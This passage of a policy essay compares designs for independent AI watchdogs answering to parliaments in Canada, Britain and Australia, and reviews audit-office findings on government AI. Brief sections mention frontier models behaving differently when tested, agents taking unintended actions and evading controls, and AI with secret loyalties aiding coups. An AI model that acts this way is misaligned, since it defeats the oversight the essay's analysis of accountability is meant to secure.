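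Ontario abolished three posts but gave much of their work to officers who had their own staff and did not answer to ministers. Victoria kept its Auditor-General and gave him a grander title, but removed most of the people who did his audits. Victoria's change looked smaller but was probably more dangerous, because it affected the main check on all government spending.

### Did publicity and elections deter the governments?

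Publicity led Kennett to keep performance audits and Ford to keep a French-language commissioner, but both governments still passed their Acts within weeks of introducing them.

Rebellion by their own MPs did not stop these governments either. Pescott gave up his seat and Labor won it, but the coalition still had a comfortable majority. In Ontario, Amanda Simard, who represented many French speakers, left Ford's party over the cuts. She later joined the Liberals and lost her seat to a Progressive Conservative in 2022.

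Ford's party increased its majority at that election and won another in 2025. Few voters are likely to put the fate of a commissioner ahead of hospitals or taxes. A new AI commissioner would have fewer defenders than Victoria's auditor, who had an old, familiar office and a well-organised campaign. Even the auditor had to wait for an election that left three sympathetic MPs holding the balance of power.

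### Entrenchment without a codified constitution

Entrenchment can bind a parliament that is subject to a higher law. In 1929 the parliament of New South Wales required a referendum before anyone could abolish its upper house. When Labor members tried to repeal the requirement the next year, the state's Supreme Court and the High Court of Australia both upheld it (*Referendums in New South Wales*).

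Britain has no codified constitution above ordinary Acts, so it is much harder for Parliament to bind itself. In 2011 Parliament passed an Act that normally required two-thirds of all MPs to approve an early election. Boris Johnson failed to reach that threshold in 2019, so his government had Parliament pass a short Act setting an election date, which needed only a simple majority. A British government could get around a two-thirds rule protecting the Comptroller and Auditor General in the same way.

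New Zealand also lacks a codified constitution, but its experience is more encouraging. Its Electoral Act 1993 requires either 75 per cent of MPs or a referendum to change certain basic rules, such as the voting age. The section that sets this requirement is not itself protected, so a simple majority could repeal it. Governments have still respected it, partly because each major party expects to be in opposition again and would not want its opponents to rewrite the election rules alone. A similar rule protecting a watchdog would be worth having, but it would depend on the restraint of the government it was meant to limit.

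## Proposals for an AI commissioner who answers to parliament

Canada, Britain and Australia have each had proposals for an independent AI watchdog, but none has become law. Canada came closest with its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have created an AI commissioner inside the industry minister's department. Several witnesses told MPs that the commissioner should answer to Parliament instead.

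### A commissioner inside the industry department

The Canadian government introduced the Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which also rewrote the privacy rules for businesses. The Act would have regulated companies that supplied or ran AI systems, with stricter duties for "high-impact" systems. In autumn 2023, François-Philippe Champagne, then the industry minister, published amendments that expanded the commissioner's role. OpenMedia's *AIDA Priority Recommendations Package* (2024), which the digital rights group wrote with two other organisations and several academics and campaigners, sets out his text beside their own.

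Under Champagne's version, the powers were divided as follows:

- **Appointment.** The minister could designate a senior official of the department as commissioner, to help the minister enforce the Act. If the minister designated nobody, the minister would do the job.
- **Audits.** If the commissioner had reasonable grounds to believe that a company had broken the rules or was likely to, the commissioner could audit it. The commissioner could also order the company to audit itself or to hire an independent auditor.
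- **Orders to stop.** The minister could order a company to shut down a system that posed a risk of imminent and serious harm.
- **Penalties.** The cabinet would design a system of fines by regulation, and could let the minister choose who ran it.
- **Reporting.** The commissioner had to publish an annual report on a website, but did not have to present it to Parliament.

David Neal, the British borders inspector whom the Home Secretary dismissed, at least came from outside the department he inspected. Canada's AI commissioner would have been a civil servant working for the minister, in a department that was also trying to help the AI industry grow. OpenMedia and its co-signatories said this created an obvious risk of conflict of interest. The commissioner might have wanted to audit a Canadian company while colleagues in the same department were trying to attract investment to it.

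The Act did not apply to federal government institutions. It also exempted any product, service or activity under the direction or control of the defence minister, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service or the Communications Security Establishment, which intercepts foreign communications. Regulations could extend this exemption to other federal or provincial agencies. The commissioner would have had no power over a model that a private company built for the intelligence service and ran under the service's direction. The Assembly of First Nations, which represents First Nations across Canada, called this exemption "chilling".

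Making the commissioner an officer of Parliament would therefore not have brought the government's own AI under scrutiny unless MPs had also removed the exclusions.

### What witnesses told MPs

The industry committee of the House of Commons heard evidence on the bill in 2023 and 2024. Brian Masse, a New Democrat MP, asked one panel about making the commissioner an independent officer of Parliament, and suggested that Parliament could do this before the bill passed or even without it. In the transcript on openparliament.ca, he compared the idea to the Privacy Commissioner and the Competition Bureau. Only the Privacy Commissioner is an officer of Parliament. The bureau enforces competition law independently but is part of the industry department, which makes it closer to what the government was already offering.

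Ignacio Cofone, a law professor, told the committee that an independent officer would bring "enormous benefits". Bill C-27 would have created a tribunal to deal with privacy penalties, and as a second-best option, Cofone suggested in his evidence on openparliament.ca moving some of the AI commissioner's powers to it and appointing more experts. The commissioner would still have worked for the minister, but the tribunal would have made some of the important decisions. This would have protected companies from an unfair commissioner better than it protected the public from a timid one, because a tribunal can decide only the cases that reach it. The cabinet would also have appointed the tribunal's members.

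Alexander Jarvie, another witness, called independence from the ministry "imperative" in testimony published on openparliament.ca. He thought a parliamentary officer sounded like a good way to achieve it, but he cared most that someone outside the ministry enforce the rules.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, also supported the idea. Rachel Curran, who ran its public policy work in Canada, told MPs that having the commissioner report to Parliament was "a great idea". According to openparliament.ca, she favoured it because the bill let the commissioner audit companies and access user data they held, a power she said no liberal democracy had created before. Meta was in an open dispute with the government at the time over a law requiring it to pay for news, so it had its own reasons for not wanting ministers to hold such a power. Its support still suggests that a large company would not necessarily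 see an officer of Parliament as more hostile than a minister.

The government did not move the post. In a 2023 guide to the bill, the industry department argued that in a fast-changing field, decisions about enforcement would affect policy, so the same minister should direct both in the early years. This is reasonable for a new law whose details nobody had yet worked out, because officials who wrote the rules would quickly learn which ones companies could not follow. But ministers seldom give up powers voluntarily, and the argument does not explain why the bill had no date or procedure for making the commissioner independent later.

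### A draft based on the Privacy Commissioner

OpenMedia and its co-signatories would have preferred MPs to take the AI Act out of the bill and start again. In case the committee went ahead with the Act, they drafted the clauses needed to make the commissioner an officer of Parliament, copying them closely from the law on the Privacy Commissioner.

| | Champagne's version | OpenMedia's draft |
|---|---|---|
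| Who chooses the commissioner | The minister | The cabinet, after consulting party leaders and with the approval of both houses |
| Security in the job | No fixed term | Seven years, renewable; removal only for cause and at the request of both houses |
| Order to stop a dangerous system | The minister | The minister or the commissioner |
| Reports | An annual report on a website | Annual and special reports to both houses |
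| Public complaints | No procedure | Anyone can complain in writing |

The draft also gave the commissioner a home committee in Parliament, which many Canadian officers lack. That committee would have reviewed the Act every three years, and the minister would have had 90 days to respond.

The draft copied an existing officer's law, including weaknesses such as renewable terms and interim appointments without a vote. The co-signatories wanted the office to have enough money for technical experts, but they proposed no independent way of setting its budget. The commissioner could hire outside specialists temporarily, but would need approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, to set their pay. AI engineers are expensive, so the ministers could have kept the commissioner from employing people who understood the systems.

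The penalty for obstructing the commissioner was a fine of up to $1,000. That might deter an official worried about a conviction, but it would be too small to deter a company the size of Meta.

The draft would also have narrowed the exclusions, so that the Act covered AI that the defence and security bodies bought commercially, but not systems that the government developed itself. The co-signatories suggested dealing with the rest of the public sector through other laws, such as the Privacy Act.

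### How the bill ended

Bill C-27 was still in committee when Justin Trudeau announced his resignation on 6 January 2025 and had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and killed the bill. Masse lost his seat in the election that April.

Mark Carney's government then appointed Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, who said in June 2025 that he would put less emphasis on regulation than the previous government had. The Trudeau government had set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2024 to study the risks of advanced AI. The institute belongs to the industry department and has no power to audit a company or stop it from releasing a model.

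By December 2026 MPs were considering a new standing committee on AI, a more modest step than creating a commissioner. Legree (2026), in *MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament’s agenda*, reported interest from several parties. Existing committees had been doing many separate studies of how AI affected different industries and groups of people.

A committee could question ministers and companies in public, but it would not have an auditor's staff or the time to examine a system for months. It would be more useful alongside an officer than in place of one, since it could hold hearings on the officer's reports.

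### Should a watchdog that gives orders answer to a minister?

The main objection to an AI commissioner who answers to Parliament is that the commissioner could use powers for which, in a Westminster system, a minister normally answers to the House. Ministers can ignore an auditor's advice and defend their decision in the House, but a commissioner who can fine a company or shut down its product makes the decision instead. If the commissioner shut down a hospital's diagnostic system by mistake, MPs would want to question someone they could vote out of office, but the minister could truthfully reply that the government had no part in the decision.

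New Zealand's criteria would probably rule out such a commissioner, but Canada already has officers who do more than report. Since 2019 the Information Commissioner has been able to order a federal body to release records, and the body must comply unless it asks the Federal Court for a review. The Conflict of Interest and Ethics Commissioner can fine ministers who miss deadlines for declaring their interests, though only up to $500. Neither officer needs a minister's permission. Requiring it would be absurd, since ministers and their departments are the ones being ordered or fined.

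An example more relevant to private AI companies than those orders against the government comes from British Columbia, whose Information and Privacy Commissioner is an officer of the provincial legislature. In 2021 four Canadian privacy commissioners jointly found that Clearview AI, an American company, had broken privacy law by collecting billions of photographs from the internet for its facial recognition system. The federal Privacy Commissioner could only recommend that it stop, but British Columbia's commissioner ordered it to stop offering its service in the province using photographs of residents collected without consent, and to do its best to delete them. Clearview challenged the order, and the province's Supreme Court upheld it in December 2024.

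Bill C-27's own privacy provisions undermined the objection, because they would have let the federal Privacy Commissioner, an officer of Parliament, issue binding orders to companies and recommend fines to the new tribunal. The government still insisted that the official who regulated companies' AI should work for the industry minister.

The objection is stronger against an officer who makes the rules. How much risk from AI the public should accept is a political choice, because it involves weighing safety against jobs, medical progress and national security. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) concluded that such decisions must ultimately rest with the government, which is accountable to Parliament. Otherwise, an unelected commissioner who disliked AI could set standards that no company could meet, and voters could not hold anyone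 accountable.

Parliament could avoid this by dividing the work. The cabinet would make regulations and defend them in the House, the commissioner would investigate and enforce them, and companies could appeal to a court. Ministers could not then quietly tell the commissioner to leave a favoured company alone. OpenMedia's draft did much the same, since it kept the cabinet's power to make regulations.

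Orders to stop a system are harder to fit into this arrangement. The test in the Canadian bill, a risk of "imminent and serious harm", requires some judgement about how much risk is too much. An appeal may also take months, and a company could lose its customers in that time even if it eventually won. Parliament could let the commissioner issue such an order for a few weeks and require a judge to approve any extension. This would not satisfy people who think only ministers should hold such a power, but it would limit the damage from a mistake.

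This difficulty does not arise for a commissioner who only inspects the government's own AI and reports the findings, since that is close to what an auditor already does. The objection applies to one kind of AI commissioner and should not rule out the others.

### Britain's call for a single AI regulator

Britain has no equivalent of the Canadian bill. The government promised in July 2024 to seek legislation on the most powerful AI models, but more than two years later it had not introduced any. Instead, at least 13 regulators have responsibilities related to AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026). When the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, examined the regulators' powers in February 2026, the hearing was mostly about funding and how well the regulators worked together.

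On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended going further, with an AI Bill and a new regulator. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found that no single body coordinated the regulation of AI, which left gaps where people could be harmed without any means of redress. The committee's announcement of the report, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), described a single, independent statutory body that would take up concerns about AI, monitor harms, write codes of practice and punish wrongdoing.

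*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the regulator would be able to pull systems off the market. The committee also wanted Parliament to ban the development of very powerful AI, including superintelligence, where it risked causing widespread and very serious harm, such as by escaping human control.

The committee's announcement did not specify whether the regulator would answer to ministers or to Parliament, the question that had divided the Canadian government and its critics. It also did not specify who would appoint the regulator's head or set its budget. "Independent" and "statutory" could describe either an officer of Parliament or a public body sponsored by a government department, the usual form of regulator in Britain. The difference might not matter much for private companies, but it would matter a great deal if the ban on dangerous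 systems applied to the state, because the regulator might then have to enforce the ban against the ministers who had chosen its head.

The Open Rights Group, which campaigns on privacy and free speech online, had been more specific eleven days earlier. According to MLex's *UK urged to create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group* (2026), it called for a watchdog that was independent of government and industry, adequately funded and accountable to Parliament. The watchdog would oversee AI in the public sector and elsewhere, and could block systems and require audits. Three parliamentarians supported the group's report. The proposal was close to the Canadian idea of an officer of Parliament, but it covered the government's own systems, which the Canadian bill had left out.

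The government has not accepted or rejected the committee's proposal. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July, and his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, now attends cabinet. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, the chair of the business committee, who had asked about the government's approach. Narayan said the government was still examining how existing institutions should respond and was considering every kind of intervention, which could include a regulator.

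The government was due to reply formally to the human rights committee by 14 November but had not published a reply by 1 December, according to the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). The ten campaigners and academics who signed the letter asked Burnham for an AI Bill that guaranteed an independent oversight body with enough power and money to do its job. A delay of just over two weeks is not very long by Whitehall standards, and the government may have wanted to answer several committees together. But a select committee can do little about a late reply except complain, as the Public Accounts Committee found when it waited for an answer on secret spending.

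While the human rights committee waited, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its own report on 18 November. It listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, including the lack of any power to demand access to a model or halt its release. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. The business committee pointed out that the institute is not a regulator and cannot force a company to act when they disagree about whether a model is safe.

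### A resignation at the information regulator

A new British AI regulator might well resemble the Information Commissioner's Office, which already had binding powers over companies and public bodies. In February 2026 the office commissioned an independent investigation into a complaint about the conduct of its own head, John Edwards. By 10 June he had temporarily lost his responsibilities (Scroxton, 2026, *ICO strips commissioner Edwards of responsibilities in HR inquiry*). He resigned on 19 June, after the investigation found a case to answer. According to Civil Service World, he accepted that he had at times shown poor judgement and made inappropriate jokes that caused offence.

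The law protected Edwards from dismissal much like an officer of Parliament, since removing him would have required an address from both Houses. Like Sir John Bourn in Britain and Martin Matthews in New Zealand, he resigned, so Parliament never had to vote. The staff who complained got a result within a few months, which suggests that the head of a watchdog can have strong protection from ministers and still be held to account.

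The office has since become the Information Commission, with a board that took over at the end of September. On 26 November the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, announced a review of the commission's culture, accountability and governance, and appointed Karon Monaghan, a barrister who specialises in employment and equality law, to lead it. She said the earlier investigation had considered one person's conduct but not the conditions that allowed it (Nandy 2026, *Launch of the Independent Review of Culture, Accountability and Governance*). Monaghan will not reopen the findings about Edwards or make findings about other named people. She is due to report in early 2027.

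There are good reasons for such a review, and Nandy has promised to publish the report and give it to Parliament. The minister is being more open than New Zealand's all-party committee of MPs, which kept its review of Matthews secret. Monaghan will also examine the Commission's relationship with its sponsor, Nandy's department.

Although the Commission had input into the terms of reference, it is still awkward that a minister chose the person who will recommend changes to a regulator with powers over her department. Nothing suggests that Nandy wants a weaker regulator, but a future minister who did could use a real scandal to redesign an office that had been causing trouble. If an AI regulator worked on the same model, MPs might reasonably want a parliamentary committee to appoint anyone reviewing it.

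### Australia's adviser without enforcement powers

The Australian Human Rights Commission tried to avoid most of the argument about binding powers. In the final report of its Human Rights and Technology project, published in 2021, it recommended an AI Safety Commissioner who would mainly help existing regulators. Edward Santow, then the Human Rights Commissioner, led the three-year project. He worried that regulators, though they understood their own fields, lacked the technical knowledge to tell when an AI system was breaking the law.

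The proposed commissioner would have trained and advised those regulators, monitored how organisations used AI, and published guidance for government and business. For example, a regulator investigating a bank's automated lending decisions could have asked the commissioner's engineers to explain how the system worked, then used its own powers against the bank. The Human Rights Commission wanted the law to make the office independent of government, but did not propose making the commissioner an officer of parliament. It left open whether the office should be new or part of an existing body.

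This commissioner would have been fairly easy to make an officer of parliament, but also easy to ignore, because it would not have fined anyone or written binding rules. Neither the coalition government in office in 2021 nor the Labor government elected the next year created the post. In November 2025 Labor instead announced an AI Safety Institute to test advanced systems and advise ministers and regulators. The institute does some of what Santow wanted, but it is part of the industry department, as Canada's planned commissioner would have been in that country.

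## What watchdogs have found when examining government AI

Audit offices have begun to examine how governments use AI, and most of the problems they have found are also common in other audits. Departments kept incomplete lists of their AI systems, skipped their own checks or bought products without giving much weight to accuracy. The auditors seldom tested a model themselves, and none of their main audits covered a government building a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems).

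### How to audit a machine-learning model

A machine-learning model finds patterns in examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, so an auditor cannot simply read the rules and compare them with the law. *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, joint guidance from the audit offices of Britain, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway, suggests topics and tests for auditing these models and includes a spreadsheet to guide auditors through them. Readers need some knowledge of quantitative methods but do not have to be experts in machine learning. The guidance draws partly on pilot audits, according to the German audit office's announcement of it, the Bundesrechnungshof's *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*.

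Suppose a department uses a model to choose which benefit claims its staff should check for mistakes. An audit would involve six tasks:

1. Make an inventory. The auditors list the department's models, including any inside software it has bought, and find out who is responsible for each.
2. Check the data. If investigators used to check mostly young men's claims, a model that learned from their records may do the same.
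3. Read the documentation. It should show why the department wanted the model, whether lawyers approved it and who decided to start using it.
4. Test the model. The auditors run it on claims it has not seen before and compare its mistakes for different groups of people.
5. Measure the outcomes. The auditors find out whether the model has saved money, and what happened to the people whose claims it selected.
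6. Examine the controls. These include limits on who can change the model, regular monitoring and a way for claimants to appeal.

Measuring outcomes requires a comparison. If staff find mistakes in 300 of the 1,000 claims the model selected, but would have found 280 in 1,000 claims chosen at random, the model adds very little.

*Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, in the INTOSAI Journal, points out that a model is usually part of a larger computer system, so auditors also need to do ordinary IT auditing. Even a secure, well-tested model is of little use if anyone in the department can alter its input data.

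### The Australian tax office's 43 models

By June 2024, 56 federal bodies had told the Australian National Audit Office that they used AI, up from 27 a year earlier. The audit office chose the Australian Taxation Office, which relies heavily on technology, for its first audit of how an agency governs AI, published in February 2025. The tax office had built 43 of the models it was using. It used them, among other things, to identify tax returns that might be wrong so that staff could check them. None of the models made fully automated decisions.

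A team of ten carried out the audit, which cost A$892,944. They read records and emails, interviewed officials, had staff take them through the systems and analysed selected models. They looked most closely at 14 models the tax office had recently started using and at the models it used to assess claims for work-related expenses.

The auditors concluded that the arrangements were "partly effective". The tax office had a data ethics framework, but had not completed the required assessments for about 32 of its 43 models (74 per cent). The auditors found no evidence that anyone was regularly monitoring the performance of the 14 newer models. Staff had checked the work-expense models for two possible biases, but the auditors found little evidence that they had considered whether the data was suitable.

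The tax office could not show that its models were fair, though the auditors did not establish that any of them had treated a taxpayer unfairly. Without monitoring, the office might also not have noticed if a model had stopped working properly.

The tax office agreed to all seven recommendations. It had already planned some improvements, but it postponed finishing an AI policy from 2024 to December 2025 and did not aim to have a system for monitoring all its models until December 2026.

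Caralee McLiesh, who succeeded Grant Hehir as Auditor-General, said her office would concentrate on governance while it developed the skills to test how AI tools worked. Starting with governance was sensible because an auditor cannot test models that the agency has not listed, although an agency with excellent policies could still have a bad model.

Incomplete inventories are also a problem in New South Wales, where the Audit Office's *Internal controls and governance 2026* (2026) covered AI. According to IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run*, all ten agencies whose AI the auditors examined kept a register, but only four recorded the AI they had formally assessed. An auditor who relied on the other six registers would miss systems that the agencies already knew about.

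### Ontario's AI note-takers

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) contains much more evidence about how well AI systems worked. Part of the audit covered "AI scribes", which listen to a medical appointment and write notes for the doctor. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, had approved 20 companies to sell AI scribes to health-care providers.

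Before approving the companies, the agency gave each one the same two recordings of simulated appointments. Medical professionals then compared the systems' notes with what the doctor and patient had said. All 20 approved systems made mistakes:

- 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed;
- 9 invented information, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned;
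- 17 left out key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

The auditors obtained the evaluators' comments and worked out why the companies had passed, without having to run the systems themselves. Accuracy counted for 4 per cent of the marks and a presence in Ontario for 30 per cent. There was no minimum mark for accuracy, so a company could score zero for accuracy, security and bias controls and still win approval.

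The test used only two recordings, and a doctor who reads the notes carefully can correct them. But a wrong drug in a medical record can do serious harm, and the agency had evidence of these mistakes when it approved the products.

The auditors found a similar problem with a facial recognition system that will check people's identities before they use government services online. The supplier had tested it on 214 people and described the group as "too small" in its report. The ministry responsible did not challenge this or plan further tests, although its rules required testing on representative data.

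Ontario's auditors also used the government's security software to see which AI websites its staff visited. Between April and August 2025, some 12,000 staff used about 400 such sites, of which 244 had a poor security score. Only 3 per cent of staff had taken the government's AI training. The ministry accepted all five recommendations addressed to it, while Supply Ontario accepted four and part of a fifth.

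### Fewer audits in Ottawa and Wellington

Canada's federal Auditor General, Karen Hogan, has done less on AI than her Ontario counterpart, but her office has tested the federal tax agency's chatbot. An MP noted at a hearing, transcribed on openparliament.ca, that the chatbot answered two of six questions correctly. Six questions are far too few to measure a chatbot's accuracy, but the test was easy to run and anyone could understand the result.

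Hogan's office presented nine reports to the House of Commons on 29 October 2026 (The Canadian Press, *The auditor general just released nine reports*, 2026). None was mainly about AI. Their subjects included the army's ammunition, dental care and the border agency's new software, which still had faults after two years (Smith, *Poor oversight and vague outlines*, 2026).

New Zealand's Auditor-General does not appear to have published an audit devoted to AI, although the government's use of AI is growing quickly. In the Government Digital Delivery Agency's *cross-agency survey of use cases for artificial intelligence (AI)*, 59 public bodies reported 545 uses in 2026, up from 272 reported by 70 bodies in the previous survey.

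New Zealand's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, Brendan Horsley, has reviewed some of the most sensitive uses of AI, those in the country's two intelligence agencies. He published a summary of the review in *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence* (Horsley, 2026). He is not one of New Zealand's three officers of Parliament, but his review shows that a watchdog can examine AI inside secret agencies and still tell the public something about it.

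### Britain: surveys, supercomputers and a gap

The National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) was mostly a survey of what departments and other public bodies were doing, and it is now rather old. Of the bodies that responded, 37 per cent had deployed AI, and they reported 74 uses between them. Only 21 per cent had an AI strategy, and 70 per cent said a lack of skills was holding them back, according to UKAuthority's *Government needs a plan to achieve potential with AI*.

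MPs followed this up in the Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in government* (2025). The government had published only 33 records of how public bodies used algorithms to help make decisions. According to CADE's *UK government's AI ambitions face critical gaps, warns public accounts committee*, it had also not funded upgrades to 21 of its 72 most critical old computer systems. Old systems matter for AI because departments often cannot get good data out of them.

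In May 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) wrote to the committee to postpone the dates for five recommendations. It blamed limited resources and reorganisation, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026). The committee had at least made the department explain the delay in public, and the department still promised to carry out every recommendation in full.

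The National Audit Office's most critical recent work on computing concerned supercomputers. *DSIT's investment in research infrastructure* (2026) examined six research facilities, including ARCHER2, the national supercomputer in Edinburgh. ARCHER2 was the 22nd fastest computer in the world when it opened in 2021, but had fallen to 88th. Government reviews in 2021 and 2023 had called for a proper plan to replace ageing machines, but the government did not publish one until July 2025. In 2024 it had cancelled a much faster computer because it could not afford the machine in the short term.

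The NAO expected ARCHER2 to close in November 2026, about 13 months before the government could switch on its replacement. Building the new machine and running it for five years will cost up to £750 million, around ten times as much as ARCHER2. The auditors did not need to understand machine learning to conclude that the government had been too slow. They could also criticise the delay without questioning the policy of having a national supercomputer, because the government's own reviews had called for faster action.

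ARCHER2 is for general scientific research. The AI Research Resource, a group of computers for AI work, was not among the six facilities. The government plans to expand it twentyfold by 2030. That expansion and ARCHER2's replacement are part of a public computing programme worth up to £2 billion, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The NAO does not appear to have published a value-for-money study of the AI Security Institute either. The institute is part of DSIT, whose accounts the Comptroller and Auditor General audits every year, most recently in July 2026 (National Audit Office, *Science and innovation*). DSIT reports that the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models. A financial audit can check whether the institute spent its money lawfully, but not whether its tests would have caught a dangerous model.

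### Which steps work for a frontier model?

The six audit tasks suit a model with one narrow purpose. Some would work much less well for a frontier model, such as one under development in a state-run AI project.

| Task | With a frontier model |
|---|---|
| Inventory | Still works, but must include unreleased versions, copies and the computers that run them |
| Data | Auditors can check where the data came from, but cannot review it all for mistakes and bias |
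| Documentation | Still works, and should include safety tests, staff warnings and decisions to continue |
| Testing | Auditors can check only a small part of what the model can do |
| Outcomes | Past results are a poor guide to rare but very serious harm |
| Controls | Still works, but must cover the model's actions as well as those of staff |

A model that selects benefit claims is either right or wrong about each one. A frontier model is harder to audit because it can write software, answer questions on almost any subject and carry out long tasks with computer tools. It may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. An auditor who tried a few hundred questions could therefore give Parliament false reassurance.

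Good tests can also be expensive. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute warned that tests with small computing budgets might underestimate a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

Auditors could do more useful work on controls. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told MPs about several incidents that summer in which AI agents, working for hours or days with little human involvement, had taken significant actions their operators did not intend. OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had reported such incidents.

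Auditors could ask what such an agent had permission to access, who was monitoring it and how quickly they could stop it, then check the answers against the system's logs. They would need specialists to judge whether an agent could get around the controls, but they would not need the ability to build a frontier model.

### Skills, pay and access

Audit offices have enough skill to do more audits like those in Australia and Ontario, but they are not ready to test a frontier model on their own. The National Audit Office (NAO) plans only a small number of case studies on government AI in 2026-27, according to *The NAO's AI Strategy* (2026). It expects to use consistent methods in its priority audits between 2027 and 2029, and to make auditing AI a routine part of its work at some point between 2030 and 2035.

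That timetable may be realistic for an audit office, which must be able to defend its methods when a department objects, but it looks slow compared with the pace of AI progress. Narayan told MPs that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. If that continued until 2030, models would be completing tasks more than 200 times as long as those they could complete when the NAO published its strategy.

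Audit offices will find it hard to hire specialists. In 2024 the NAO warned that government pay was too low to attract the digital workers the government needed, with 4,000 vacancies for them in October 2022, The Press and Journal reported. Audit offices have to compete for some of the same people, and for specialists in frontier AI they also have to compete with the companies that build it.

Audit offices do not have much spare money to examine AI. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada reports that in 2024–25 it spent C$132.4 million, employed the equivalent of 752 full-time staff and completed 20 performance audits. Its plan for 2026–27 includes spending reductions. A permanent team of AI engineers would probably mean fewer audits of other things.

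Auditors could hire outside experts for a single audit, as they already do for other technical subjects. In Britain they could also borrow staff from the AI Security Institute. Borrowing staff might work well for an audit of the tax authority or the health service, but not of DSIT, because the institute's staff would be judging their own department.

Even an office with the right staff would have trouble getting access. Australia's auditor can demand information from private companies, while Britain's can generally obtain only documents that the audited body holds or controls. Neither power was designed for testing an AI model. Auditors would need accounts on the system, enough computing time to run their own tests and, for a secret project, security clearance. A department could hand over every document requested and still argue that the law did not entitle auditors to use the model.

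An auditor who works for a legislature can at least examine military AI. The United States does not have a Westminster system, but its Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, published the report *Artificial Intelligence* in October 2026. Officials told GAO that the Department of Defense had 378 uses of AI. GAO found that the office responsible for making these systems safe and trustworthy had staffing problems.

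### Robodebt and the Ombudsman

Robodebt, Australia's worst failure with automated decisions, used simple arithmetic rather than machine learning to decide that people had been overpaid benefits. The failure had little to do with a lack of technical skill. Between 2016 and 2019 the government recovered more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*.

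The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records and often spread it evenly over every fortnight of the year. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other six months. Averaging made it look as if this person had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including while on benefits. The government could then demand repayment of benefits the person had been fully entitled to. The law did not allow the government to calculate debts this way.

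The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated after people complained, and published a report in April 2017, as the law blog barnoldlaw (2021) records. This Ombudsman is not an officer of parliament. The Governor-General appoints the Ombudsman on the government's advice, and no parliamentary committee has to approve the choice. Richard Glenn, who led the investigation, was the acting Ombudsman.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later included the Ombudsman among the checks that might have stopped the scheme but did not. It found that Glenn should have doubted the scheme's lawfulness, but had neither sought outside legal advice nor recommended that anyone else do so. His report did not raise the question. According to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*, the Royal Commission concluded that this omission had given the scheme "a veneer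 of legitimacy". The investigation did some harm because ministers and officials could cite it to defend the scheme.

Officials had also made Glenn's job harder. The Royal Commission described "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis (quoted in Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023). The National Anti-Corruption Commission later investigated officials whom the Royal Commission had referred to it, and found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (*Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, 2026). It found that one of the two, Serena Wilson, a former deputy secretary of the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

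Making the Ombudsman an officer of parliament might have helped a little. Someone who has a secure term and reports to a parliamentary committee may find it easier to tell ministers that their scheme could be illegal. But the Ombudsman already had the legal power to demand documents, and the calculation behind Robodebt was easy to check. Glenn needed to ask whether the law allowed it and insist on a proper answer.

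The Royal Commission recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. In November 2023 the government promised only "appropriate oversight" of automation in public services, including AI. The NACC did not refer Wilson for prosecution because it thought there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence, partly because a court could not hear key admissions from the NACC's own investigation.

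## How a parliament could oversee a state-run AI project

Suppose a British government decides that it cannot rely on private companies for the most capable AI and starts building its own. The Ministry of Defence runs the programme on a military site, with 100,000 AI chips and a budget of £6 billion over four years. Even the programme's existence is classified. Parliament has already passed an Act creating an AI commissioner, an officer of Parliament who oversees any state-run project of this kind. The commissioner could audit the programme and station staff there, but should not approve its everyday decisions.

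Using a state-run AI project to seize power would be worse than wasting money on it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could help a small group seize power, because its leaders would no longer need soldiers and officials who might refuse to cooperate. The paper warns about AI systems that obey one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and powerful models that only a few people can use. It advises governments to avoid a single centralised project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and to build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive. The people who misused a state-run project could be ministers who command a majority in Parliament.

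Most of the rules for the new office already exist somewhere:

| Subject | Rule to borrow | Failure to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | All-party choice, a single term and a deputy with full powers (New Zealand) | Ministers choosing a friend or leaving the post empty |
| Funding | A committee of MPs puts the budget to the House (Britain) | Ministers underfunding the office |
| Notification | The ministry reports large secret projects (Britain's informal rule of 1982, turned into a legal duty) | Another secret like the Afghan scheme |
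| Access | Power to demand evidence from anyone, including privileged documents (Australia) | Refusals like those in the Petrofina and Laurentian cases |
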